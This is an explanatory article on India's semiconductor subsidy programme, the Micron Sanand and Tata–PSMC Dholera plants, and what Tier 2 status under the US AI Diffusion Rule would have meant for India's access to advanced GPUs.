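# The India Semiconductor Mission and India's place under US AI chip export controls

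## What does the India Semiconductor Mission pay for?

The India Semiconductor Mission (ISM) is the Indian government agency that subsidises chip plants and chip design, and the name also refers to the programme it runs. It began in December 2021 with ₹76,000 crore (₹760 billion, or roughly $10 billion). US companies design the processors that train and run advanced AI, and US export rules govern who may buy them. India's access to AI hardware therefore depends on US licensing decisions as well as on what its own plants can make.

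### How companies make chips, and how the US controls their export

Chip-making has three stages, often handled by different companies in different countries. Engineers first design the circuit, using specialised software that only three US-based companies produce (Bhandari, 2025, *India's Semiconductor Mission*). A fab then builds the circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Its machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light and etch away material, repeating the process over hundreds of steps. Finally, an assembly and test plant cuts the wafer into chips, mounts each in a package with electrical contacts, and checks that it works. Indian documents call such a plant ATMP (assembly, testing, marking and packaging) or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test).

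A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm). The number once matched a physical dimension on the chip and is now closer to a label, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Carmakers and appliance makers buy large volumes of chips at 28 nm and above. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, uses a 5 nm-class process.

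The H100 is an advanced graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs do many calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic inside AI models. Nvidia dominates GPU design, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither owns a chip factory, or fab, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips for both.

An export licence is a government's permission to make a particular export. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need a licence, depending on the destination and user. The seller applies, and BIS can approve the export, attach conditions or refuse. Some exports qualify for an exception and need no application. US rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology, so a GPU shipped from a fab in Taiwan can still need a US licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the licence requirement to the whole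 world, including India.

### The 2021 scheme and its rates

India's Cabinet approved the programme on 15 December 2021, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) notified the fab scheme on 21 December. *Promotion of Production of Semiconductors* (2022), a written reply to parliament by MeitY's minister, lists four schemes. One covers silicon fabs, another covers display fabs, which make screens, a third covers both compound-semiconductor fabs and assembly and test plants, and the fourth covers chip design. Compound semiconductors use materials such as silicon carbide or gallium nitride instead of silicon, often for power electronics. The Cabinet also agreed to modernise a government-owned chip laboratory at Mohali, in Punjab.

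Most of the money is for factories. Of the ₹76,000 crore, ₹65,000 crore went to chip production and ₹10,000 crore to the laboratory, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Commits 97% of Funds Earmarked for Chip Manufacturing*. That leaves about ₹1,000 crore for everything else, including chip design. A design company could recover up to half its eligible spending, capped at ₹15 crore, and then collect 4% to 6% of its net sales for five years, capped at ₹30 crore.

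Support for silicon fabs at first varied by node. The Cabinet dropped this sliding scale on 21 September 2022, as Singal (2022) reported the same day in *Govt modifies incentives in semiconductor policy to make it more competitive*. A third set of rates followed in 2026 with the programme's second phase.

| Type of plant | December 2021 | September 2022 | Second phase, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon fab, 28 nm or below | up to 50% | 50% | 40% |
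| Silicon fab, above 28 nm to 45 nm | up to 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Silicon fab, above 45 nm to 65 nm | up to 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Display fab | up to 50%, at most ₹12,000 crore | 50% | 35% |
| Compound-semiconductor fab | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Assembly and test plant | 30% | 50% | 35% advanced, 25% legacy |

The 2022 revision did little for a 28 nm fab, which could already receive up to 50%. The largest gains in the table, from 30% to 50%, went to silicon fabs above 45 nm, compound-semiconductor fabs, and assembly and test plants. The government explained the change in a PMIndia release, *Cabinet approves modifications in Programme for Development of Semiconductors and Display Manufacturing*. It said that nodes of 45 nm and above made up around half the semiconductor market, with demand from the automotive, power and telecom industries, and that an advisory committee of outside experts had unanimously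 recommended a uniform rate. Weak early interest may have mattered too. In February 2022, less than two weeks before the first application deadline, MeitY told parliament that no company had registered for either the silicon fab or the display fab scheme.

### From application to payment

MeitY's *Guidelines for Modified Scheme for setting up of Semiconductor Fabs in India* (2023) sets out the procedure for fabs. A company applies to the ISM, which appraises the technology and finances, including any agreements with future customers. The ISM then negotiates the node, capacity and amount of support, and passes its choice to MeitY. MeitY decides the amount, and the Union Cabinet gives final approval. The company and the ISM then sign a fiscal support agreement.

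The percentage applies to eligible cost, which is narrower than the investment figure in a press release. Eligible cost covers buildings, clean rooms, machinery (including second-hand machinery with at least five years of life left), research, purchased technology, and interest during construction. Land counts at the state's allotment rate or the official local rate, whichever is lower. Fees for licensing a process between joint-venture partners do not count, nor does anything the company spends before the approval letter or more than six years after it.

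The ISM pays the subsidy *pari passu*, meaning in step with the company's own money. It releases the public share of an instalment only after the company has deposited its matching share in a dedicated bank account. From the second instalment on, the company must also report how much of the plant it has finished and account for what it has spent. The ISM takes a guarantee or a charge on the company's assets as security. A company that abandons its project halfway should therefore not have received the full subsidy.

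State governments add their own money, nearly always on condition that the ISM has approved the project. According to Bhandari, Gujarat, where Dholera and Sanand are located, pays a further 40% of whatever the central government gives. If the central government covers 50% of eligible cost, Gujarat adds 20%, bringing the public share to 70%. Tamil Nadu, Odisha, Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh offer more than Gujarat, and Uttar Pradesh allows combined support of up to 100% of eligible cost. Bhandari takes Gujarat's lead over these states as evidence that subsidy size does not decide where plants go, and attributes that lead to its early semiconductor policy, its large industrial site at Dholera and the arrival of Micron.

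### How much of the money two plants take

MeitY (2025) gave parliament listed costs of ₹91,526 crore for the Dholera fab, which Tata Electronics is building with Taiwan's PSMC, and ₹22,516 crore for the US company Micron's assembly and test plant at Sanand. If the central government paid half of each, it would spend about ₹57,000 crore, or 75% of the mission's ₹76,000 crore.

The true figure looks lower, because eligible cost is lower than listed cost. Scroll, citing the Indian Express, put the central subsidy at ₹44,203 crore for Tata's two plants, the one in Dholera and an assembly and test plant in Assam. ThePrint's *Tata’s semiconductor plant in Assam to get Rs 14,044 cr govt incentive* (2026) reports that the state's industries minister told the Assam assembly in July 2026 that the central share for the Assam plant is ₹10,255 crore. Subtracting that leaves about ₹33,950 crore for Dholera,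 which is an inference, not an official number. It is 37% of Dholera's listed cost, close to the 38% in Assam. If the government is paying half of eligible cost in both cases, about three quarters of each plant's listed cost counted as eligible.

The subsidies for Sanand can be estimated only roughly. By February 2025 the government had committed more than ₹60,000 crore to five projects, according to MeitY (2025). Tata's two plants and the ₹3,501 crore that Scroll reported for CG Power's plant account for about ₹47,700 crore of that, which leaves at least ₹12,300 crore for Micron and for Kaynes, an Indian electronics company with a much smaller plant. Micron seems to be getting close to the full half of its listed cost, which would be ₹11,258 crore. On these estimates, Dholera and Sanand together take around ₹45,000 crore, about 60% of the outlay.

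The government has also paid out only a small part of the money it has committed. By August 2025 it had promised ₹62,900 crore of the ₹65,000 crore for chip production, and MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the remainder could fund only small projects. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, found that the programme spent ₹681 crore in 2023–24, ₹638 crore in 2024–25 and an estimated ₹4,300 crore in 2025–26. The 2024–25 figure was 9% of the programme's budget for that year. Menon attributes the shortfall to the scheme's design, which pays companies only as they meet their targets. The budget for 2026–27 sets aside ₹8,000 crore.

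### Results by late 2026

India approved 12 projects in the first phase, with a combined investment of about ₹1.64 lakh crore (₹1.64 trillion). PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists them as one silicon fab, two compound-semiconductor fabs and nine packaging units. One compound fab will work in silicon carbide, and the other will make micro-LED displays from gallium nitride. Dholera alone accounts for more than half of the total investment.

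Five plants, all for assembly and test, were in commercial production by September 2026. Micron started in February, Kaynes in March and CG Semi in July. CDIL, at Mohali, and Suchi Semicon, in Gujarat, followed on 17 September (Kumar, 2026, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*). The government expects the first fab to start up in 2028.

This falls short of the Cabinet's original aim of at least two silicon fabs and two display fabs, which PMIndia reported in December 2021. Chip design has also lagged. The ISM has approved financial support for 24 design projects, against a goal of 100 start-ups, though 105 small companies have received access to design software.

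### The second phase

The Cabinet approved the second phase, ISM 2.0 or Semicon 2.0, on 15 July 2026 with ₹1,27,500 crore (₹1.275 trillion), about two thirds more than the first phase. MeitY notified it on 31 August. The second phase has six pillars, which are design, machines and materials, fabs, assembly and test, research, and training. The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India could reach nearly 10% of the global semiconductor market "in the coming years", according to News On AIR's *Government notifies Semicon 2.0 scheme with 1.27 lakh crore rupees outlay* (2026).

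The new terms are less generous for plants, as the table above shows. To get 40% support, a silicon fab must invest at least ₹20,000 crore and have capacity for 40,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across. An assembly and test plant needs to invest only ₹1,000 crore.

The new pillar for machines and materials is arguably the policy's most critical addition, according to Pranay Kotasthane, a policy analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bangalore. Electronics For You noted that none of the 12 approved projects makes the equipment, chemicals or gases that chip plants use. Makers of these can now get 30% of their capital cost, plus a production incentive of 2% to 10% for equipment with Indian-made parts. For design companies, *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* (Kotasthane, 2026) describes seed funding of up to ₹15 crore, government purchases of equity, and a payment of 9% of net sales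 for five years. Research and training projects can get up to 75% of their cost.

Kotasthane worries most about the ISM's administrative capacity. The ISM must now run ten categories of support, hold stakes in start-ups and track royalties. Most of its start-up investments will fail, and officials who answer to auditors for every loss are likely to be overcautious about making them.

### Are the subsidies worth the cost?

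One economic objection is the cost per job. Assam's plant will receive ₹14,044 crore from the central and state governments and should create 15,000 direct jobs, or about ₹94 lakh (₹9.4 million) per job. The figure is higher for the programme as a whole. The government expected more than 27,000 direct jobs from the first six projects, according to The Free Press Journal's *Six Chip Manufacturing Projects Approved; To Generate Over 27,000 Direct Jobs*, and it had committed over ₹60,000 crore to the first five. That is around ₹2.2 crore (₹22 million) per direct job, excluding any state money.

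The government responds that chips are a foundational industry, so the plants should create work among suppliers and in other sectors. In Assam, counting indirect jobs brings the total to 27,000 and lowers the cost per job to about ₹52 lakh. Such forecasts are hard to check, and the cost per job is still high. Jobs are probably the wrong measure anyway, since fabs everywhere employ few people relative to their cost, and the government's main argument is about imports. India spent almost $150 billion on semiconductor imports between the financial years 2017 and 2025, and the annual bill could reach $240 billion by 2035 if the trend continues, according to an official factsheet summarised in IANS's *India goes for big push towards self-reliance in semiconductors* (2026).

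A second objection to that argument is that nine of the 12 projects are packaging units, and a packaging unit that works on foreign wafers leaves India dependent on foreign fabs. The Deccan Chronicle editorial *India's Chip Dreams Get Boost* (2026) criticized the first phase for attracting only one silicon fab, which is for mature nodes. Supporters reply that this is a sensible place to start. Mature nodes have a large and steady market, and Bhandari argues that the aim was to build only enough of the supply chain to make India more resilient.

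The government seems to have accepted some of the criticism about packaging. Ordinary packaging now gets 25%, half the earlier rate, while advanced packaging gets 35%. *Lower fab subsidy will not dent India's appeal to global chipmakers* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Vaishnaw has also defended the lower rate for fabs, saying it will not put off global chipmakers. The government still does not vary the fab rate by node, so a silicon fab gets 40% whether its process is new or decades old.

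## What do the Micron plant at Sanand and the Tata–PSMC fab at Dholera make?

Micron's plant at Sanand turns finished memory wafers from abroad into memory and storage products. Tata's fab at Dholera will make its own wafers for chips used in cars, phones and screens, but its first output is not due until 2028. Neither plant can make an advanced GPU.

### Micron's plant at Sanand

The Cabinet approved the Sanand plant of Micron, a US memory-chip company, in June 2023. The plant was the first project under the ISM, and work on the site began that September, according to PMIndia's *PM to visit Gujarat on 28th February* (2026).

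The Micron plant's budget is about $2.75 billion (₹22,516 crore), and 70% of it is public money. Manufacturing Dive reported in 2023 that Micron would invest up to $825 million, while the central government would pay half the total cost and Gujarat 20%. The budget covers two phases. According to Micron's 2023 announcement, which Electronics Era republished, work on the second phase would start in the second half of the decade and add a building of similar size.

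Micron originally expected to start production in late 2024, but Prime Minister Narendra Modi did not open the plant's first phase until 28 February 2026.

The wafers arrive at Sanand from Micron's fabs in the US, Japan and elsewhere with their circuits already in place. Some hold DRAM, the working memory a computer uses while it runs, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Others hold NAND flash, which is used for storage because it keeps data without power. Machines at Sanand connect each chip to its package by wire bonding or flip-chip bonding. Wire bonding runs fine metal wires from the chip to the package. Flip-chip bonding gives signals a shorter path by turning the chip face down and joining it to the package through tiny bumps of solder.

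After testing, some chips leave the plant as single components. Others go onto small circuit boards to form memory modules, or into solid-state drives (SSDs), which combine NAND chips with a controller. India Semiconductor Mission's *Investments*, the official table of approved projects, lists all these products. The first shipment was memory modules for laptops that Dell makes in India. TrendForce's *Inside Look at Micron’s Newly Opened Sanand Plant* (2026), drawing on Korean press reports, adds that the plant has begun producing DDR5, the current standard type of computer memory, and will package graphics memory and SSDs for data centres.

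### How much Sanand produces

Official figures for planned capacity differ. The ISM's table lists 1,352 million units a year, or 26 million a week. The government's press office gave about 14 million a week, according to TrendForce's *Micron’s Sanand Assembly & Test Plant Gets Boost With 12-Hour Shifts* (2026). The lower figure is roughly half the higher one, so it may cover only the first phase, but neither source explains the difference.

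Actual output is still far below both. Micron expects to assemble and test tens of millions of chips in 2026 and hundreds of millions in 2027. Even 99 million chips would be only about 7% of the capacity in the ISM's table. Kumar's *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand, Gujarat* (2026) reported that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, repeated the forecasts in September 2026. Mehrotra also said the plant's current capacity exceeded the memory needs of India's entire laptop market. This comparison does not commit Micron to supplying India first, and he said in the same speech that Sanand's products were going to customers around the world (Business Standard's *Micron to scale up semiconductor assembly, testing in India next year* (2026) carried his remarks).

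Micron has good reason to expand quickly, since in August 2026 it could meet only about half the demand from its data-centre customers, according to TrendForce. That month Gujarat let the plant run 12-hour shifts, within a 48-hour week, so that expensive machines stop less often for shift changes. At full capacity Sanand could account for up to 10% of Micron's global output.

### Does Sanand handle high-bandwidth memory?

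High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the DRAM placed beside an advanced GPU. A large AI model requires the GPU to fetch huge amounts of data at every step, faster than memory modules elsewhere on the circuit board can deliver it. HBM is faster because it consists of stacked DRAM chips, linked by vertical connections through the silicon, in the same package as the GPU. Micron's HBM4, designed for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, has 12 layers and holds 36 gigabytes.

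Sanand almost certainly does not package HBM. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) list the Indian plant under ordinary assembly and test, and place HBM packaging at a separate site in Singapore, which should add meaningfully to supply in 2027. When Micron (2026) announced the Sanand opening, it described the work in India as "conventional assembly and test" and contrasted it with the advanced packaging it plans in the US. The ISM's product list does not mention HBM either. This is an inference, because Micron has not explicitly ruled out HBM packaging at Sanand.

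The Sanand plant still contributes to AI hardware, because AI servers need ordinary DRAM and SSDs as well as GPUs. Micron expects data centres to take more than half of the industry's DRAM and NAND in 2026.

### Tata's fab at Dholera

The Cabinet approved the Dholera fab on 29 February 2024. Tata Electronics is building it at a listed cost of ₹91,526 crore. At full capacity, the fab would start processing 50,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across, at nodes from 28 to 110 nm.

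The ISM lists three types of product: power-management chips, which control the voltage that reaches the other parts of a device; display drivers, which switch the pixels of a screen; and logic chips, which process data. The intended buyers make phones, cars, televisions and communications equipment. In announcing the approval, PMIndia also promised "high performance compute chips" at 28 nm, though these are further from AI hardware than the name suggests.

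Tata had never run a fab, so it depends on Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker. PSMC helps design the plant, trains staff and supplies the manufacturing processes, which a newcomer would need years to develop alone. PSMC's spokesman, Eric Tang, said the most advanced process in the partnership is 28 nm. Tata would need another partner, or its own research, to move to a more advanced one.

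It is unclear whether PSMC owns any of the fab. The Cabinet announcement and the ISM's table both describe PSMC as a technology partner, and neither mentions a shareholding. A stake could affect the subsidy, because the ISM's rules exclude licence fees between joint-venture partners from eligible cost. Separately, Micron completed its purchase of PSMC's site at Tongluo, Taiwan, in March 2026.

### A later start, on an older process

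Tata originally planned to begin commercial production by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said commercial operations would begin in mid-2028, about 18 months later than planned. He repeated the year in September when discussing the plant's first wafer, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). India Briefing (2026) gives a later target for commercial operations, the financial year 2029–30. A fab can produce its first wafer well before it sells chips in volume, so a first wafer in 2028 would be consistent with the later date.

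The process will also be older than Tata had indicated. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plans, reported in July 2026 that the fab would mainly use 90 nm technology. 凤凰网科技's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the story, includes replies from both companies. Tata's spokesperson said the plan had always been to start at 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later. Tang said chipmakers commonly introduce mature processes first.

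Tata confirmed in its reply that production will not begin at 28 nm. The claim that this was always the plan is harder to accept, because chairman Natarajan Chandrasekaran wrote in the annual report of Tata Sons, the group's holding company, for the year to March 2025 that the group had chosen 28 nm as the start of its chip business. Tang's point is still reasonable, since a new workforce will make mistakes and it is cheaper to learn on a simpler process.

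The order matters commercially because 90 nm chips go mainly into low-end industrial products and cars, where margins are thinner, and the process could become obsolete within years. Phones, communications equipment and a growing number of cars use 28 nm chips, making that node one of the most valuable mature ones. Hsiao (2026) called the change a sign of how far India has to go in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*. The change need not reduce Tata's subsidy, since the government now pays the same rate at every node.

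### Equipment, suppliers and customers

On 16 May 2026 Tata signed an agreement with ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML will provide equipment and technology for Dholera, according to India Briefing. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading-edge fabs use, but a fab working at 28 nm and above does not need them.

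Tata announced a group of further partners at the Semicon India conference in September. Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026), published on 3 December, lists them:

- Fujifilm plans to invest about ₹700 crore, in phases, in a materials plant at Dholera.
- Sumitomo Chemical may supply photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, along with high-purity chemicals.
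- Kelington, a Malaysian engineering company, will install infrastructure and systems in the fab.
- Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, will work with Tata to prepare production of its MOSFETs, which are simple power switches.
- L&T Semiconductor, an Indian chip designer, will explore having its chips made and packaged by Tata.
- Ascendas Firstspace, from Singapore, will develop a 363-acre park for suppliers.

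These agreements vary in how firm they are. Sumitomo's is a memorandum to explore a collaboration, according to Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Sumitomo Chemical to boost India’s chip supply chain* (2026). Kelington's involves work on the fab itself and should speed up preparations for wafer production, according to Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Kelington to advance development of Dholera Fab* (2026). Nexperia and L&T are potential customers, and the fab needs many customers to sell 50,000 wafers a month. Tata's leadership said in the December report that construction was at an advanced stage and the fab was on track, which can only mean on track for the revised timetable.

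### Could either plant replace imported GPUs?

An advanced GPU needs three things that neither plant provides.

| What an advanced GPU needs | Sanand | Dholera |
|---|---|---|
| A processor chip at a leading-edge node | Makes no wafers | 28 to 110 nm, starting at 55 and 90 nm |
| High-bandwidth memory | Packages conventional DRAM and NAND | No memory products planned |
| Advanced packaging to join the two | Wire bonding and flip-chip, for memory | Wafers only |

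The gap is widest in fabrication. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use a 3 nm-class process, and the older H100 uses a 5 nm-class one. TSMC began mass production at 2 nm in 2025 and earns most of its revenue from 5 nm and below. Nvidia used to build its largest GPUs at 28 nm, and the last of them, in 2015, had 8 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. Dholera could in principle make a processor like the 2015 GPU, but a data centre would need far more of them than H100s, and far more electricity, to do the same work. Tata has not announced plans to make any GPUs.

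Better fabrication alone would not be enough, because the finished processor has to be mounted next to its HBM on an interposer, a thin layer with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC does this work in Taiwan. Another ISM project, the US-backed 3D Glass plant in Odisha, comes closer to this work than Sanand or Dholera. It is intended to make glass interposers and packages, and the ISM lists AI computing among their uses. It would supply a part of the package, not the GPU or the memory.

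### The case for mature chips and packaging

Supporters of the two plants don't generally present them as a source of GPUs. Policy Circle's *India Semiconductor Mission enters the production phase*, an essay by Sweety Supriya of B.R.A. Bihar University, calls packaging a credible way into the industry because it builds supplier networks, a trained workforce and experience of running complex plants. There is some early evidence for this. Hanmi Semiconductor, a Korean equipment maker, is sending engineers to Sanand to train staff, and Fujifilm's planned plant would bring materials production to Gujarat. Micron had about 7,000 employees in India by September 2026, though many work in its Hyderabad and Bengaluru design centres, which are older than the factory.

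The case for security of supply is stronger for Dholera than for Sanand. Cars, telecom networks and power equipment depend on mature chips, and a shortage of even a cheap chip can stop a production line. A domestic fab would give Indian manufacturers an alternative to foreign suppliers, even if it still had to import machines and some chemicals. Sanand offers less protection because it depends on wafers from Micron's foreign fabs.

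Supriya's test is whether the plants reach volume production on time and whether domestic suppliers of materials and equipment emerge. Sanand opened more than a year late, but Micron expects its output to rise steeply in 2027. Dholera is about 18 months behind its original schedule, and the main materials companies to come forward so far, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical, are Japanese.

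## What would Tier 2 status have allowed India to import?

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Indian buyers could have obtained licences for about 50,000 H100-class GPUs between 2025 and 2027, and companies that BIS had approved in advance could have installed many more in India. Before the rule, most Indian buyers needed no licence. India never had to comply with the limits, because BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

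### India's position before 2025

The US first restricted advanced GPUs in October 2022 to target China, and widened the controls a year later. Whether a sale needed a licence then depended on the chip, the country and the type of buyer, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries into lettered groups. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for exports to countries in Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners.

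The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024) listed India in none of the D groups, so a US company could ship H100s to an Indian buyer in any quantity without a licence. The main exception was a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as the Indian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. The bureau's general bans on certain users and uses still applied.

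India was also in the favoured Group A:5. BIS moved it there in August 2018, making it the 37th member. The Federal Register notice (2018) cited India's status as a Major Defense Partner and its membership of three of the four international export control regimes (all except the Nuclear Suppliers Group). Membership gave India wider use of a licence exception for sensitive goods. It made no practical difference to GPUs, since India was outside the D groups anyway, but it shows how highly US export officials ranked the country.

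For India, Tier 2 was a step down from that position. Only 18 allies were on the new exempt list, so about half of Group A:5, including Poland and Switzerland, moved down with India. Buyers in some Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries gained, because they had previously needed a licence for any advanced GPU and could now place small orders without one.

### A licence requirement for the whole world

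The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. It required a licence to send an advanced GPU to any destination and set different terms for three groups of countries. The rule did not number the groups, but lawyers and analysts soon did, for example in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

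- **Tier 1** was the US and 18 allies. Six were outside Europe: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The other 12 were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies based there could generally buy advanced GPUs without a licence if they certified how they would use them.
- **Tier 2** was every country on neither of the other lists. It included India, Israel, Singapore and Yemen.
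- **Tier 3** was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. BIS would presume that it should refuse their applications, as it already did.

BIS gave three reasons for controlling AI worldwide. First, exporting advanced chips or models, even to allies, raises the risk that they will be stolen or diverted to hostile countries. Second, foreign companies need large numbers of chips if the benefits of AI are to spread. Third, the US must keep its technological lead, which may require American developers to build large clusters abroad. The rule therefore aimed to keep the largest clusters in low-risk countries while letting other countries develop models "short of the frontier". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated the commercial aim more plainly, saying that the world's AI should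 run "on American rails".

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Exporters needed a licence for the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless a published model was already as capable. BIS would by default refuse licences for companies based in Tier 2 countries. A company based in Tier 1 could still store such weights in India under strict security, and the rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet. Indian users could therefore have kept using the best American models, but an Indian company would have struggled to get its own copy.

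### From 790 million TPP to 50,000 GPUs

BIS set its quotas in total processing performance (TPP), not in numbers of chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher just by processing shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

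The worldwide requirement applied to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance relative to their area. An H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold.

Each Tier 2 country received a single quota of 790 million TPP to cover all of 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more exact figure of 49,901 and estimates their cost at roughly $1.25 billion. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards the quota, and a chip that failed or left the country stopped counting.

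Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them fit into the quota. The counts below follow CSIS.

| Nvidia product | Approximate TPP | Number within India's quota |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 |

The total computing power India was permitted to import would have stayed the same, but the number of chips would have fallen as each chip became more powerful. CSIS describes this, a little misleadingly, as a shrinking quota, and estimates that it would cover only about 6,400 GPUs of the generation expected in 2027.

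India's share of the world's computing power would have shrunk. The quota was fixed for three years, while BIS wrote that leading developers increase the scale of their training several times over each year. In early 2025, 50,000 H100s was still a lot, twice the number of GPUs that CSIS gives for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, which used older and slower GPUs. A single Indian buyer running the whole quota as one cluster at 40% of peak speed would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about two months. By 2027 a cluster of that size would probably have been far behind the leaders.

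### Four routes for chips to reach India

An Indian buyer could import GPUs directly in three ways, and could also rent them from a foreign cloud company with data centres in India.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counts against India's quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the country, or up to 1.58 billion with government assurances | 50,000, or up to 100,000 | Yes |
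| National VEU | 1.58 billion per company at the end of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal VEU | 7% of the company's worldwide computing power | Depends on the company | No |

**Small orders** needed no licence, but the buyer had to certify that it was within its annual limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the legal text, the limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a business group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The text also required the seller to ship directly to the buyer, which ruled out stock held by a local distributor.

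**Ordinary licences** were for larger orders from companies without special status. Each application needed a purchase order or similar contract, so that companies could not reserve quota for chips they had no firm plan to buy. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its quota and then refuse further applications. It could raise the quota by up to 100% if the Indian government gave assurances that it would protect the chips.

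**National validated end user (VEU)** status was the route to a large Indian-owned data centre. BIS would vet a company once and let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Several companies could hold the status in India, each with its own limit. The limit rose every quarter until 2027, and BIS set it to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known AI cluster, had 100,000 H100s, according to Sahu and Rao's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Takshashila Institution, 2025).

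Under these conditions, a data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, pass an outside audit every year, and have no windows in its core server areas. The company had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from China, report its chip inventory and customers to BIS twice a year, and show that it could verify the chips were still in India. It also could not train an unpublished model above the 10²⁶ threshold there without permission.

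The legal text is inconsistent about whether national VEU status requires an agreement with the Indian government. One passage says the US "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status, while another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. Sahu and Rao thought approval was implausible without such an arrangement, given the amount of computing power involved.

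**Universal VEU** status was for companies based in the US or another Tier 1 country, including the large American cloud providers. A single approval covered data centres in most of the world. The company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. A US company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US provider with the equivalent of one million H100s could have installed 70,000 in India, more than the country quota. Indian customers could have rented them, but the American company would have owned them and been accountable to BIS for their use.

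India was also eligible for an older type of VEU approval, from 2007, that covers a wider range of goods. Sahu and Rao found it unclear how this would have worked with the new quotas.

### Was 50,000 the most India could have?

The widely quoted cap of 50,000 GPUs applied only to imports under ordinary licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips for either type of VEU did not count towards it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either. A separate exception covered chips that companies needed to develop, make or store hardware, provided the companies did not use them to train AI models.

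The rule set no overall maximum for India. One Indian company with national VEU status could have held more than six times the country quota by 2027. But India would have gone from buying on an open market to needing US approval for the largest amounts, and BIS could withdraw VEU status from a company that broke the conditions.

### Why Washington might have kept India out of Tier 1

BIS said it exempted countries whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the US and its allies. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 exempt countries as allies that had explicitly aligned with US policy on China. India had not done so to the same degree. CSIS suggests that India fell into Tier 2 because of its legacy of nonalignment, despite its close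 strategic and trade ties with the US.

The simplest security argument for the quotas is that chips could be diverted to China. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. CSIS explains that the US chose quotas partly because it could not police every sale, so it would limit the surplus that might leak to China. India's relationship with Russia raises a similar concern. Sahu and Rao warned that the US might tighten India's limits if Indian companies re-exported chips to Russia, though they offered this as a hypothetical.

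India's place in Group A:5 does not fully answer the concern. It reflected India's membership of agreements on weapons and sensitive technology, and a good record under those agreements does not prove that a country can track thousands of commercial servers through resellers. The uniform quota is harder to defend on these grounds, because BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same number regardless of the risk in each.

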